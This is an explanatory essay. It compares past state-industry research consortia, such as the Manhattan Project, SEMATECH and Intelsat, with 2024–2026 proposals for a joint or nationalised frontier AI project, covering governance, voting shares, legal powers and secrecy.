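# Lessons from past state-industry research consortia for a joint frontier AI project

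## What such consortia are, and what is proposed for frontier AI

A state-industry consortium is a technical project that a government and several firms fund, staff or govern together. The United States has used them to build atomic bombs, fly a reusable spacecraft, make better computer chips and design more efficient cars. Since 2024 a growing number of people have proposed something similar for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several companies, usually called labs, now compete to develop these models. Some proposals would replace the labs with a single consolidated project. Others would keep the labs but change who funds them, who owns them or what information they share with each other.

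People disagree about whether a merger would make AI development safer. A single project would have no domestic rival to race, so in principle it could move more slowly. But outsiders would also have no domestic rival to compare it with, and they might find it harder to see what it was doing. Both expectations are partly guesses about how large joint projects behave, and the historical projects are the best available check on them.

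Some of these projects are consortia only in a loose sense. The Manhattan Project, for example, was not one in the legal sense, because the US Army directed the work and companies carried it out under contract. The broad usage is still convenient because the proposals for AI vary as widely as these past projects did.

### Four forms

In a state project run through contractors, the government sets the goal, pays for the project and usually owns the sites, while companies and universities do most of the work. A contractor-operated facility is a site that the government owns and a company or university runs under contract. During the Manhattan Project, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs. Contractors in such a project do not own the result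 and have no formal vote on its purpose, but they can hold considerable practical power because they employ the people who know how the plant works. In an AI project of this form, the government would probably own the data centres and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the labs would supply the researchers.

In a jointly funded research body, the member firms remain competitors. They pay dues, lend staff and use the results, and the government adds money. SEMATECH, the American semiconductor consortium in Austin, Texas, worked this way. Its members developed manufacturing methods together and kept selling rival chips. Labs in an AI version might jointly study how to secure data centres or test models for dangerous abilities, and each would keep its own model weights.

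Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, is the closest precedent for a jointly owned operating company, although until 2001 it was legally an international organisation that behaved much like a business. Besides doing research, such a company owns equipment, sells a service and earns revenue for its members. The AI equivalent would train models and sell access to them, with governments and labs as shareholders.

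The loosest arrangement is an agreement to share only research, with no common site or product. Under the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles (PNGV), federal agencies and the three big American carmakers coordinated research on fuel economy, and each carmaker then built its own prototype.

Real projects mix these forms. NASA, the US space agency, ran the space shuttle through contractors. From the mid-1990s, it handed much of the daily operation to United Space Alliance, a company that Boeing and Lockheed Martin owned jointly.

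### Six historical cases

| Project | Dates | Members | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | US Army, industrial contractors, universities | About $2 billion, all federal | Build an atomic bomb during the Second World War |
| US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) | 1947–1975 | Five civilian commissioners, with company and university contractors | Federal appropriations | Make nuclear weapons; promote and regulate civilian nuclear power |
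| NASA's shuttle programme | 1972–2011 | NASA, with Rockwell, Morton Thiokol, Martin Marietta and other contractors | Federal appropriations | Build and fly a reusable spacecraft |
| SEMATECH | From 1987; federal funding until 1996 | Fourteen US chipmakers at the start, and the Defense Department | About $100 million a year from the government in the early years, which the firms matched | Recover ground lost to Japan in chip manufacturing |
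| Intelsat | 1964–2001 as an intergovernmental body | Governments and their telecommunications operators, in the end from more than 100 countries | Members' capital, in shares tied to their use of the system | Run a global satellite network |
| PNGV | 1993–2002 | Federal agencies, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors | Federal research budgets and the carmakers' own spending | Develop a family car with up to three times the usual fuel economy |

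Most of the AI proposals start from the Manhattan Project. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes its scale, using the official history and wartime papers. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who oversaw wartime research, guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, but it eventually cost five times that. At its peak in June 1944 the project employed around 125,000 people, nearly one American in a thousand, and the great majority did not know what they were making. About 80 per cent of the money went to Hanford and Oak Ridge, the sites that produced the plutonium and uranium, and only 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb. Wellerstein describes the project as a huge collaboration between the military, civilian government, contractors and universities. The comparison with AI holds up rather well here, since a national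 AI project would also spend most of its money on construction, chips and electricity.

The civilian AEC took over the bomb plants and their contractors from the Army on 1 January 1947. It later had to regulate the nuclear power industry as well as promote it, until Congress split the two roles between separate agencies in the mid-1970s.

SEMATECH was a response to a smaller emergency. In the mid-1980s American chipmakers were losing ground to Japanese firms, and officials in Washington treated this as a matter of national security. The government funded the consortium and also took major trade measures, according to *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Because of those trade measures, it is hard to say how much of the industry's later recovery SEMATECH caused.

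### Proposals for a national AI project

Martin and Halina found that calls for a Manhattan Project for AI were already common in 2019, when a former official of the Pentagon's research agency thought such a project might be necessary just to match the competence of a three-year-old. In November 2024, the idea became an official recommendation of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which monitors the security side of trade with China for Congress. The commission's annual report, introduced by its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024), contained 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the top one was to fund artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the intellectual work people can do. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the recommendation as calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

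The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to grant the work a DX rating, the highest priority in defence procurement, which puts a programme's orders ahead of other customers'. When Axios (2025) asked commissioner Michael Kuiken what the project would involve, he answered, "It has to be contract vehicles with AI companies," and left the details to the executive branch. None of this requires the labs to merge, because a government can hold contracts with several competing suppliers, as the Pentagon often does. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* similarly describes the calls for such a project as a way to mobilise public and private talent around AI infrastructure.

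Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone much further in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Frightening demonstrations of AI, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the labs, would change the mood in Washington. The leading labs would then merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected the arrangement to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or perhaps a joint venture of cloud providers, labs and government, rather than the military employing the researchers directly.

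Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, though he also argues for the outcome. He thinks no private company can keep its model weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service. He also thinks elected governments, with courts and a tested chain of command, rather than chief executives, should control what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in existence. Finally, he thinks competing labs would rush through the most dangerous period because a lab that paused to solve a safety problem would fall behind, while a merged project could use some of its lead to proceed carefully. He concedes that he is not confident a government project would handle these decisions competently. His case is comparative, so it depends on the private alternative being as bad as he says.

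The forecast could also be wrong even if AI becomes as powerful as he expects. Electricity and computing both mattered enormously to armed forces but stayed largely in private hands, with governments controlling particular military applications. AI could follow the same path.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how a national project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at all tasks, could work and how it could fail. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year on the question and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, that parts of the data-centre supply chain are open to sabotage, and that a national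 project would need checks, comparable to the nuclear chain of command, to stop any one person or group from using the technology alone. Much of the evidence about the labs is difficult to test because it comes from unnamed insiders, although the report also cites public cases of theft and hacking. Harris and Harris leave the form of the project fairly open. Their options include outright nationalisation and government contracts, and many of their recommendations could go ahead without a national project.

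In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief AI officer, object to the Manhattan Project as a model for AI development and propose the Apollo moon programme instead. By their estimate, both programmes took about 0.4 per cent of US economic output a year, equivalent to some $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at one device, whereas Apollo was public and civilian, and its technology spread through the economy. Chessen and Martell fear that secret, centralised development would destroy public trust and provoke a militarised race that China might win, helped by its ability to build power plants quickly. Their programme would fund AI education, civilian applications, safety research, alternative technical approaches, data infrastructure, energy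 and diplomacy with China.

The proposal is much broader than Apollo, which had a single goal and a deadline. It borrows Apollo's openness more than its organisation, and would leave the labs as separate companies. Apollo's reputation has improved over time. Wellerstein notes that many Americans at the time saw it as extravagant Cold War propaganda.

A "SEMATECH for AI" would be even narrower. Labs would jointly fund research that all of them need and none can easily sell, such as security or testing methods, and would compete on everything else. The philosopher William MacAskill has drawn on Intelsat for a design in which several countries would own shares in the project.

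### An international monopoly

The most complete merger proposed is international. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban all other advanced AI development. The institution would put safety ahead of speed, beginning with models no more capable than existing ones and expanding only after proving them safe. It would be among the most secure facilities on Earth, and its benefits would go to every country that signed.

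The ban distinguishes MAGIC from the American proposals. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse any training run above a set amount of computation, with 10<sup>24</sup> operations as the suggested figure, and would control exports of advanced chips. Leading models passed that figure long ago, so a ban at that level would now outlaw ordinary commercial work. Hausenloy and colleagues also expect that the limit would have to keep falling, because as algorithms improve, a dangerous model will need less computation. They acknowledge that one central institution might slow safety research by narrowing the range of approaches, and suggest that a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs could replace the single site, though it would be somewhat less secure. They set aside whether governments would agree to any of this, which is a large omission because the safety case for MAGIC assumes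 that the ban works.

### Nationalisation

In 2026 the debate turned to public ownership. On 18 June, Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to give the public half ownership of the largest AI companies, as his office announced in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund like Norway's, would hold the shares.

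Others wanted to go beyond half. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) held that the case for doing so was stronger than most people realise. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman wanted the government to take the companies without paying their owners, using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, gave a different argument for nationalisation in a Guardian article, which InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026) summarised. Training a leading model is very expensive, and a better one may replace it within months. Chinese developers, meanwhile, release open models that are nearly as good. If investors decide that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot survive under these conditions, Schneier and Sanders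 argue, the government should consider taking them over and running them for the public.

Some Republicans have also warmed to public ownership, and Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) scorns them for it. In June, Adam Thierer gave the free-market reply in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He treats "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (equity stakes or profit-sharing) as versions of one mistake. Under either, he argues, officials would end up deciding which firms deserve support and which technical approaches get built, and markets are better at discovering this. He would deal with the risks and the wealth through general regulation and broad-based taxes. His objection is strongest against a real monopoly. It also counts slower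 development as a pure loss, which someone worried about a race would dispute.

The 2026 debate tends to conflate public ownership with consolidation, which are separate matters. Under the Sanders bill, the public would own half of several companies that could go on competing as hard as before. A consolidated project could also be wholly private. Of all these proposals, only MAGIC and the merger Aschenbrenner predicts would clearly replace several labs with one project.

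### The position in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others remain separate and still train frontier models in competition with one another and with Chinese developers. The federal government has become more involved with them but has not taken control. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and his department has since brought AI companies into its Genesis Mission Consortium. The R Street Institute cites reports that senior Trump administration officials have held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about federal shareholdings or profit-sharing. The president has issued orders on AI, and several bills to regulate frontier models are before Congress. Aschenbrenner's forecast extends through 2028, so its outcome is not yet known.

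### How far the analogies carry

Six cases are a very small and unrepresentative sample. People remember the Manhattan Project because it produced a bomb, and the shuttle partly because two were lost with their crews. Historians rarely write about joint projects that quietly achieved little. Five of the six cases were also American, and the other, Intelsat, was largely an American creation. The cases cannot be used to estimate how often joint projects fail, but they can show how particular arrangements worked, including who could refuse permission, how secrets leaked, and what happened when a member firm wanted to leave. These mechanisms may well recur in an AI project if the conditions behind them do too.

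Fame also distorts which past project people choose as a model. Wellerstein, writing years before anyone proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, counted calls for new ones on cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. The phrase became common in American books only after the Soviet Union fell, and by then it meant little more than a large government investment. He argued that anyone who meant it seriously would also have to want secrecy above every other concern, a Congress told very little, and a purpose that could shift with almost no debate, as the original's did from deterring Germany to bombing Japan. He allowed one exception, for a threat on the scale of a Nazi atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner and the Harrises believe that superintelligence in Chinese hands would be such a threat. Chessen and Martell reject the premise because they expect AGI to resemble a general-purpose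 technology, useful in countless fields, and they think the idea of a "wonder weapon" itself comes from the Manhattan comparison. History cannot settle this disagreement because it is about what AI will turn out to be.

The nuclear comparison has nonetheless become the standard one. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds it throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press, and argues that it is misdirecting policy. She grants that the analogy rightly draws attention to power held by one person, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can make a similarly solitary decision to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release, and the harm from a released model comes later, when users turn it to malicious ends.

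A commercial difference underlies that one. There was no atomic bomb industry in 1942, so the Army could build one and own all of it. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that in AI the main actors, the patents and the investment are already private. A merger would have to absorb companies with customers, shareholders and debts. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, sees the financing as the real break with the 1940s, and repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

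SEMATECH, Intelsat and PNGV are closer to AI in that each dealt with firms that had businesses to protect, but their work posed no danger of catastrophe. The Manhattan Project's work did pose that danger, but there was no commercial market for it. The AEC comes closest to combining commercial interests with catastrophic risk, because from the 1950s it oversaw private companies that built and ran reactors while it was still making weapons. Even in that case, the government had owned the technology first.

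## Who controls the project

Control of a joint project depends on its formal structure, but also on who chooses its head, who funds it, who settles disputes and what members can take with them when they leave. The Manhattan Project, SEMATECH and Intelsat handled these matters very differently, and the designs for a joint AI project borrow from all three.

### The Manhattan Project's chain of command

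President Roosevelt left broad policy on the bomb to the Top Policy Group. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists its members as Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The Army picked Leslie Groves to run the work. Bush seems to have had little part in the choice, because he was taken aback when Groves, then a colonel, visited him unexpectedly and said he was in charge. According to a history from Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Bush sought reassurance from Groves's superiors, and their support calmed him somewhat.

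On 23 September 1942, Stimson named a Military Policy Committee to supervise Groves, with Bush as chairman. That December, Bush (1942) described the committee in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* as "in general charge" of developing and making the bomb and of plans for its use, with Groves "in executive charge". Groves was also a member of the committee and signed its minutes. In the minutes of 10 December, Groves (1942) recorded decisions to find an isolated site for the plutonium plant, to build an electromagnetic plant of 500 tanks, and to have Conant and an admiral gather intelligence on Germany's progress.

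A committee this small could take large risks quickly. On 12 November, on the advice of Groves and Conant, it cancelled the centrifuge, one of four competing methods of producing bomb material. It moved the other three to full-scale construction without pilot plants, and the project's scientific committee approved these decisions two days later, according to Atomic Archive. No member firm had a vote, and no shareholder could object to paying for three methods at once.

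The federal government funded the Manhattan Project without waiting for Congress to grant the money. By December 1942 the Army's Chief of Engineers had made $85 million available from construction funds he already controlled. Vannevar Bush asked that the Chief be allowed to sign contracts for more than he had, and that the president request another $315 million early in 1943. Congress knew very little about the project, so its power over spending gave it little control.

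The companies had more bargaining power than their place on the chart suggests. Groves badly wanted DuPont to build the plutonium works, and the firm's president agreed only after Roosevelt telephoned him, according to the Nuclear Museum. Critics had accused DuPont of profiteering in the First World War, and the firm wanted to avoid a repeat. It agreed to work for its costs plus one dollar, gave the patents to the government and promised to stay out of the bomb business after the war, as Atomic Archive describes. Groves wrote that even the dollar was included only for legal reasons, in an account reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*.

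DuPont insisted on protection from liability. Bush's December report recommended that the government bear every loss arising from the work, whatever the cause. The dangers he mentioned included an accident that would destroy all life over a large area, though he thought the chance very slight. Roosevelt initialled his approval, and DuPont kept a photostat. No private firm could have insured such a risk, so the state had to carry it. A government that took AI labs into a national project might well have to offer similar terms, which would remove one of the labs' financial reasons for caution.

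DuPont also influenced the plan before it agreed to build the plutonium works. Groves put three of its employees on the committee of engineers that reviewed the whole programme in November 1942. The committee recommended hiring experienced operating firms and giving them "full responsibility and corresponding authority" for progress. Union Carbide, which operated the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, and the University of California at Los Alamos worked under the same division of roles. Neither had a formal say in what the bomb was for.

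When a contractor left, the government kept the plant and could bring in another company to run it. DuPont withdrew from Hanford after the war, and General Electric took over the site. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont returned in 1950, again for a fee of one dollar, when the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a plant for the hydrogen bomb. An AI project could replace its contractor as easily only if another company had people able to do the work, and a merger of all the leading labs would leave no such company.

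### SEMATECH's board of customers

Member companies controlled SEMATECH. They planned the research, lent the consortium about 60 per cent of its technical staff, typically for two years, and paid at least half of the budget. Their executives sat on the board, which also had one voting member representing the 138 firms that supplied the industry with equipment and materials. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, attended board meetings but was not a member. Congress had deliberately limited the Pentagon's power to change the research programme.

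In *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the consortium had worked well, largely because its members led it. The members knew their own weaknesses in manufacturing and had their own money at stake. Their senior executives helped set priorities and noticed when projects fell behind. Under pressure from them, SEMATECH tightened its management and cut its active projects from about 60 in 1990 to 37 in 1992.

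DARPA was more active in SEMATECH than its formal role suggests, because it could withhold the federal half of the money. In May 1988, before it would pay, it made SEMATECH promise to produce a detailed operating plan and spend at least a fifth of the budget on outside research. According to *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs* (Benzmiller 2011), a doctoral dissertation on DARPA's role, the consortium still had no chief executive that spring, and DARPA told the board to appoint one or lose the funding. The board then chose Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel. DARPA forced the board to make an appointment but left the choice of person to the board, which is about as much control as a minority funder can expect.

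More formal supervision was slow to arrive. The law that authorised the funding also required an advisory council with members appointed by the president. Almost two years later, the Pentagon had not sent the White House the names of the industry members, according to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989). Both sides told the auditors they were happy with DARPA's oversight, so perhaps nobody missed the council.

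Benzmiller is much more critical of the arrangement than GAO. He argues that the government got no tangible technical return on its investment because it had given up the right to set the direction. The Pentagon had its own interests, such as specialised chips and advanced lithography, but the members mostly had different ones. The two verdicts are compatible, since GAO was asking whether the consortium helped the industry and Benzmiller whether the state got what it needed. GAO also relied more on evidence from participants. It interviewed suppliers and former staff on loan, most of whom were satisfied, although it also heard from ten chipmakers outside the consortium, which had generally benefited slightly at most. GAO was unsure whether the success could be repeated elsewhere.

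For AI, the lesson that industry should lead applies best to work the labs already want done, such as securing data centres. A board of labs would be poorly suited to making its own members delay a profitable model, and a funder in DARPA's position could do little to force a delay beyond withdrawing its funding.

Companies could leave SEMATECH easily. Two of the fourteen founding members, LSI Logic and Micron, withdrew in 1992 and kept their factories and products. GAO complained that nobody had set criteria for ending the government's participation. SEMATECH's officials suggested continuing federal support until one of the largest members quit because it was no longer getting enough out of the consortium. In the end, the consortium itself ended the arrangement. William Spencer, Noyce's successor, asked for no more federal money in 1994.

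### Intelsat's weighted votes

Intelsat had to share control among governments of very unequal power. The United States had the technology and money to build a satellite system alone, but it wanted partners largely for political reasons, since a system imposed on the developing world would have been poor propaganda against the Soviet Union. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the compromise in detail in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

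The 1964 agreement made an American company, Comsat, the manager of the whole satellite system. Congress had created Comsat in 1962. Telecommunications carriers owned half of its shares and the general public owned the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Comsat awarded the contracts for building the satellites and had ordered the first one before the partners signed the agreement.

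Members invested and voted in proportion to their expected use of the system. The negotiators estimated that use from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Including the domestic calls helped the United States because of its traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. New members would dilute that share, but the agreement guaranteed that it would never fall below 50.5 per cent, so no decision could pass against American wishes.

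The partners were protected by a rule that the United States needed 12.5 per cent of the votes beyond its own for fourteen important decisions. Canada, Japan and Australia held 8.5 per cent between them, so at least four percentage points had to come from Europe. For some of the fourteen, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch, but the Americans could eventually go ahead with the support of Canada, Japan and Australia. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously, which may have been because the system encouraged compromise or because the smaller members knew they would lose a vote.

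The United States obtained these favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them. Talks began in 1969. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise early in 1970, a working group spent the rest of that year turning it into a draft agreement, and the members settled the text in May 1971. The definitive agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system. Comsat lost its role as the system's manager after a transition that ran to 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up regional satellite systems, which the interim agreement had ruled out, so a dissatisfied group could now partly leave. American officials had expected to lose influence and accepted the result.

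### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) adapts the 1964 bargain to AI. He calls it work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four provide essential parts of the chip supply chain. He leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more existing labs to build AGI, and members would stop training frontier models outside it.

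The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Ten per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that refrain from frontier training and from attacks on members. Later buyers, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Shareholders would vote in proportion to their equity, except for companies, which would have no votes.

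With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could make every ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include which lab gets the contract, what values the AI has, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and any change to the treaty. MacAskill's list does not include choosing the project's head, setting its budget or starting a training run. The United States could presumably decide these alone, within a general safety policy that would need a two-thirds vote.

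The founders' test matters more than equity in major decisions. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all eight other founders would together have 67 per cent, barely over the threshold. But any four founders could block a measure whatever their shares, and four average-sized ones would own only 7.5 per cent of the project. The United States' partners would hold at most 48 per cent, so they could block its proposals but could not outvote it or make it act.

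The arithmetic changes if shares without votes drop out of the total.

| Shares that count | US share of the votes | Two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 per cent | 52.0 per cent | No |
| 88.5 per cent, if companies buy half of the last 23 | 58.8 per cent | No |
| 77 per cent, if companies buy all of the last 23 | 67.5 per cent | Yes |
| 67 per cent, if countries in good standing cannot vote either | 77.6 per cent | Yes |

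If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only the other 77 per cent carried votes, the United States would have two thirds of the votes by itself, and only the founders' test would constrain it. Companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points, which sounds unlikely. But the project would sell those shares in stages, so only 77 per cent would exist before the first sale, and the United States might start with two thirds. The last row of the table is also possible, because MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for non-members in good standing.

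MacAskill writes that the United States would get 52 per cent of the votes, so he may intend a fixed share. If so, the treaty would need a rule fixing it. The draft treaty in his appendix has a more serious gap, since it includes the two-thirds vote but omits the founders' test. A United States with 67.5 per cent of the votes could therefore amend that treaty alone.

### How Washington could bring the labs in

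All of these designs need the labs to take part. The easiest way to get them to join is to offer contracts, which a company may in principle refuse. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 showed how much pressure the government can put on a company that refuses its terms. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop its limits. Lawfare reported that the administration responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk and announcing a government-wide ban on its products.

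Courts have divided over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found the designation to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of defence work. The threat of exclusion could make other labs more willing to accept the government's terms, although exclusion itself does not bring a lab into a national project.

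Hegseth had first threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes the Act's powers by their reach. The government routinely puts its orders ahead of other customers' orders, and nobody seriously disputes its power to do so. The Act also lets the president require companies to accept contracts, and lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he chooses. Governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

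The government's case depends largely on whether it wants an existing product or a new one. It could argue that Claude without the contractual limits is the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't sell Claude without those limits to anyone, and federal regulations normally let a company reject orders for items it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government on this point. Forcing a lab to retrain its model would be harder to defend, because it looks like an order for a new product and might violate the First Amendment if training a model counts as expression.

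A forced merger would go further. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes how the government might compel the labs to accept contracts for its own project, then allocate so much of the country's computing power to it that nobody else could train a frontier model. The labs would remain private companies but could do little independently. She notes that a literal reading of the Act seems to permit this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Researchers could also resign even if their company were compelled to take part.

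President Trump claimed in September that existing law, including the Defense Production Act, already lets him deal with AI threats. Experts replied that nobody had tested the Act on frontier models, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026). A stopgap package moved the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported the package's signing in September. A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but let the president use its priority powers only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). He can declare a national emergency himself, so the new condition may not restrain him much.

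Buying shares would avoid some of these disputes. In June, Trump told reporters that he liked the idea of making the public a partner in the AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly floating a plan for the leading companies to give American public funds 5 per cent of their equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A 5 per cent stake would bring in dividends but give no control over decisions unless it came with special rights. Even the 50 per cent stake that Bernie Sanders proposes would leave open whether the fund's managers were to direct the companies or simply hold the shares.

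Outright seizure has the weakest legal basis. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the steel mills on his own authority, although the country was at war in Korea. Congress could authorise a takeover of the labs, but the Constitution would still require the government to pay the owners fairly.

### Votes against possession

Suppose four founders of an Intelsat for AGI block the release of a model, but an American president wants to release it anyway. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States, and American companies would probably employ most of the people who know how to run them. The other members could protest and leave, but no court could enforce their votes inside an American data centre.

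MacAskill worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres once they have produced AGI, and he proposes physical as well as legal safeguards. Half of the computers would be in founding countries other than the United States. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them without the consent of six founders.

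These safeguards would make the treaty harder to break, though a determined host could probably get around some of them. A government planning to seize a data centre would try to disable the switch first. Split weights protect a model in storage, but the computers must decrypt it in some form to run it, and whoever controls the building might be able to copy it then. Even if the weights stayed safe, the host would have the chips and staff to train another model. The computers abroad may be the best protection because the partners would keep them after a break, but the partners would also need people who could use them.

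A host country's promises may not protect its partners, as Britain found after contributing scientists to the Manhattan Project. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. But the plants and the weapons were in the United States, and in 1946 Congress passed an atomic energy law that cut off most cooperation. Britain then had to build its own bomb.

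Intelsat is the encouraging case, since the United States gave up its majority there without resisting. But a global satellite network needs ground stations and customers in other countries, so the partners could back their votes by refusing to connect. By contrast, a country that held an AI model's weights and enough computers could use the model for research or weapons without anyone's cooperation.

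Who holds the model also matters inside the United States, where a company may know things about its model that the government does not. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the department considered authorised. Even if the government took over the data centres, it would still depend on the people who train the models, as the Army depended on DuPont's engineers.

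The allies do have leverage through the chip supply. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines that advanced chips require, and Japan, South Korea and Germany provide other essential parts and materials. MacAskill suggests that they could refuse to supply an American project that shut them out, or threaten to supply China instead. Such threats would be most effective while the project was still growing, because chips already installed would keep working. Under his draft, the permanent terms could wait until five years after AGI arrives. By then the allies might have much less to withhold than Intelsat's members had in 1969.

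## Secrecy and security

A powerful model is worth much less to the government that holds it if foreign spies can copy it. The Manhattan Project had the same problem, since it needed many people and any of them might leak what they knew. The Army relied on compartmentalisation, telling each person only what their task required. This hid the project from most Americans, including most of Congress, but it did not keep out Soviet spies. It also created a safety risk, because engineers at Oak Ridge were told so little that they planned to handle uranium in a way that could have killed them.

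### Need to know

Scientists were the first to keep atomic research secret. In 1939 refugee physicists in the United States asked their colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission, and most agreed after war broke out in Europe. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, the programme's leaders turned it over to the Army in 1942 partly because they thought the Army could best enforce security. They wanted to hide Allied interest in a bomb from Germany and Japan so that neither would speed up its own work or send spies and saboteurs, and so that the weapon would come as a surprise.

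The Army's rules allowed a person to have classified information only if he needed it to do his job, and only as much of it as the job required. Staff worked in small teams and could not inspect or discuss what other teams were doing. The Army applied the same principle to industry by splitting up the blueprints of the production plants and telling manufacturers not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. Plant managers divided their orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that nobody could guess the purpose. Badges showed each employee's clearance, and construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue ones, according to the Nuclear Museum. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, officials gave workers a plausible but false explanation of what they were making.

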